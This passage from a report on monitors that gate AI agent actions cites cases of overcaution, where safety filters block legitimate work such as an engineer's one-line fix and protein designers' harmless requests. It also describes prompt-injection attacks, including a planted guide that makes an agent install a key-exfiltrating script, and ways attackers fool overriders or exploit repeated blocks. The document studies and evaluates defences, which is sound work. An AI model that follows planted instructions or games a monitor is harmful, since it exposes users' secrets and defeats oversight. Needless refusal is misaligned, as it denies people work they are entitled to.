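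*Kairos* runs the agent in a virtual machine, and the monitor checks every file change and network request that would leave it. The monitor refuses any action that a fixed rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else.

Deferred file changes go into a copy that only the agent can access. If a network request needs only a confirmation, the monitor holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue. Before any of these effects become permanent, a separate language model or a person reviews what has happened and releases or refuses them. The monitor can't hold requests for content, such as a web page, because the agent needs the real reply.

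For example, an online guide tells an agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many legitimate guides give the same instruction, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent saves a version, the script tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor refuses the request and, based on this evidence, discards the script too.

The table shows results on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

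| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Progent did worse here than in its developers' own tests. When the researchers made *Kairos* refuse everything it would normally defer, the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of the harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. Deferral thus doubled the work completed with no measurable loss of security. In the runs without attacks, the reviewing model wrongly refused only once.

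Holding effects works less well on open-ended tasks. On a second benchmark, agents under attack completed 37.1 per cent of their tasks with the monitor and 55.5 per cent without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90 per cent of their usual rate, compared with 62 per cent for two or more. Later steps may depend on an effect that never happens. The monitor also cannot erase the stand-in reply from the agent's memory, although it can discard files.

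Attackers who repeatedly adapted their text succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. They mainly exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The benchmarks used simulated tools, so they did not test whether an agent could break out of the virtual machine.

### Explaining and limiting blocks

Telling an agent why the monitor blocked it can prevent useless retries. *Kairos* tells the agent which actions it withheld, explains that the rest of the user's request is still valid and instructs the agent to continue. On AgentDojo, agents under attack completed 69.5 per cent of their legitimate tasks with the monitor and 59.8 per cent without it, partly because the notice directed them back to the user's task.

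Designers can have the monitor choose from a short list of reasons, to limit how much its explanations reveal to attackers or steer the agent. With eight possible reasons, an explanation carries at most three bits of information. But CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes how even a refusal without an explanation can point to a vulnerability.

A limit on consecutive blocks, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, keeps a monitor from obstructing a task indefinitely. When the monitor reaches the limit, the decision should pass to a person, because automatic approval would let an agent get a harmful action through by repeating it. But anyone who can trigger enough blocks can then interrupt the user at will.

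### Blocks and approvals that expire

Designers could also make a block lapse unless a person confirms it within a set time. A mistaken block that nobody reviewed would then not stop work forever. A monitor would also need a person's agreement to keep steering an agent through refusals.

If blocks expire unless a reviewer confirms them, a backlog could release harmful actions. Suppose a monitor makes 240 blocks a day, of which one in six is correct, and a reviewer can check 160. The other 80 expire, which lets through about 13 harmful actions a day. An attacker could increase this number by triggering more blocks. Expiry is therefore suitable only for actions that someone can reverse afterwards.

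*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that reviewers become less reliable as cases pile up, and that the monitor's threshold determines how many cases they get. It therefore proposes a threshold that depends on the reviewers' workload. This can prevent more errors than a fixed threshold, but the monitor will then treat the same action differently on a busy day.

Approvals are safer if they expire. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an approval covers one exact action and becomes invalid if the rules or the relevant circumstances change before the action takes effect. If a monitor approves a payment in the morning and the user cancels the order at noon, the payment needs a new check. But on a busy system, circumstances may change so often that the agent spends much of its time requesting new approvals.

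### Override, appeal and repair

An override lets a single blocked action through, whereas an appeal is a request to reconsider the decision or the rule behind it. Overrides are quick, but people who often use them may stop reading the warnings, as some doctors do with drug alerts. An attacker may also try to deceive the person who can override a block. That person should therefore check the exact command and its target instead of relying on the agent's description.

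To appeal a block, users need to know what triggered it. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (Van de Meer, 2026) describes a Claude Code notice that the reason was "cyber" and that an older model would answer instead. But Anthropic's filters check all of the model's input, including files and search results, so the cause may be text the user didn't write.

An appeal also has to reach someone who can change the result. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes losing access to OpenAI's security programme through a technical fault that the company confirmed. A new check then found the user ineligible, and support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval. This is only the user's account, but a second user reported the same problem.

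The monitor should not be able to veto its own repair or shutdown, so engineers need a separate route for both. An attacker would want to use the same route, so a company could require two engineers to approve each change and keep a record of each change that neither engineer can alter.

### Vetted access for professionals

AI companies now relax their filters for professionals whose identity and work they have checked. In the break-even rule, this vetting lowers p. Suppose one in 100 members of the public who ask for a working attack on a software flaw wants to misuse it, but only one in 10,000 vetted researchers does. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the monitor should block the public and allow the researchers. An unverified claim in the request cannot lower p in the same way, because attackers can make it too.

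The safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The company offers three levels of exemption, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking security flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
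| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test security | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees violations of its policies. It also warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

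Anthropic's competitors have similar programmes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Daybreak has separate levels for defensive work and simulated attacks, and that Google gives vetted defenders a leading model without its cybersecurity restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends vetted access to biology. Anthropic's exemption covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help the protein designers whose harmless requests Claude often refused.

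Vetting puts a burden on honest users. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes being blocked in Claude Code during a one-line fix to their own product, for a flaw that Claude had just found. Anthropic says that developers don't need special access to fix known problems, but the filter evidently sometimes blocks such fixes anyway. The engineer objects to the wait, the identity check and the requirement to let Anthropic retain data, and adds that criminals can use models without safeguards.

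In an emergency, even a two-day wait may be too long. Vetted accounts are also more valuable to thieves, because they give access to a more permissive model. OpenAI therefore requires individual users in its programme to have hardware security keys, which makes joining even harder.

### Three applications

The safe point to stop a coding agent is just before any changes leave its isolated copy of the project. The monitor can hold uploads, deployments and messages until the tests have run, then judge the held actions together. If the task involves linked changes to several live servers, the monitor should approve the whole set before the first one starts. If the monitor does not respond, the agent can continue to read, edit and test, but nothing should leave the copy. The programmer can override blocks on private work. For a shared branch or a live service, the override should come from the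 person responsible for that branch or service, and the agent should have no way to enter the override itself.

A medical information service needs a different design, because withholding an answer can be dangerous. Suppose a parent asks whether a child has swallowed too much of a medicine. Wrongly blocking the answer might do 1,000 units of harm, compared with 10 for a question asked out of curiosity. If a harmful answer does 10,000 units of harm in either case, the monitor should block when the probability of a harmful answer exceeds 9.1 per cent for the parent and 0.1 per cent for the curious user.

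The monitor can safely stop an answer only before the patient receives any of it, because a partial answer might include a dose but leave out the warning. If the monitor blocks the answer or doesn't respond, other software should send a fixed message, written in advance by clinicians, that gives emergency numbers and offers a transfer to a person. This message must not need the monitor's approval. A clinician on duty may release a blocked answer after reading the conversation. The patient may ask for that review but shouldn't be able to release the answer alone. If patients get the fixed message too often, they may start to ignore it.

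The third case is a robot that delivers supplies in a hospital. If it is about to hit someone, it should stop at once. Otherwise it should continue to a safe stopping point where it blocks nobody, such as a marked bay beside the corridor. A robot that stops in a doorway could delay a patient on the way to surgery, much as stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. The robot should therefore enter a doorway only if the monitor has already approved a way out.

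When a robot loses contact with the monitor, it should slow down, rely on its own collision sensors and drive to the nearest bay. The hospital needs enough bays for all its robots, since a network failure could send them there at the same time. Anyone nearby should be able to stop a robot, but only trained staff on the spot should be able to override a block and move it, because a remote operator might not notice a person standing behind it.

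### What testers should report

Besides the harms that a monitor misses, testers should report four things about how it affects legitimate work.

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | The number per task, whether they cluster, and how many leave a task in an unsafe state |
| Delay | The typical and the longest wait for a verdict, and how both grow when many agents share the monitor |
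| Behaviour under attack | Wrong blocks, delays and completed work while an attacker tries to disrupt the monitor |
| Time to correct a wrong block | How long until the affected person can continue, and until the same mistake no longer affects others |

A combined score can hide these drawbacks. *Kairos* scores defences by multiplying the share of harmless tasks completed when there is no attack by the share of attacks that fail. Its own defence scored best on the open-ended tasks, even though agents under attack completed fewer of those tasks with it than with no defence. The study left out attacks meant to make the monitor unavailable. It did report that the defence added about two milliseconds to each file operation and increased the text the language models had to process by 17.7 per cent in ordinary use and 33.6 per cent under attack.

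An unrelated robotics paper, also called *Kairos*, proposes a broader comparison for machines in the physical world. Different systems would attempt the same tasks, and researchers would record unsafe events, what it takes to recover from them, human interventions and delays, as well as completed tasks.

The time it takes to correct a wrong block can matter more than the number of wrong blocks. Suppose two monitors have the same false-positive rate and each wrongly block ten actions a week. If a colleague can lift each of the first monitor's blocks in five minutes, the people affected wait 50 minutes in total. If each of the second monitor's blocks requires an application that takes two days, they wait 20 days.
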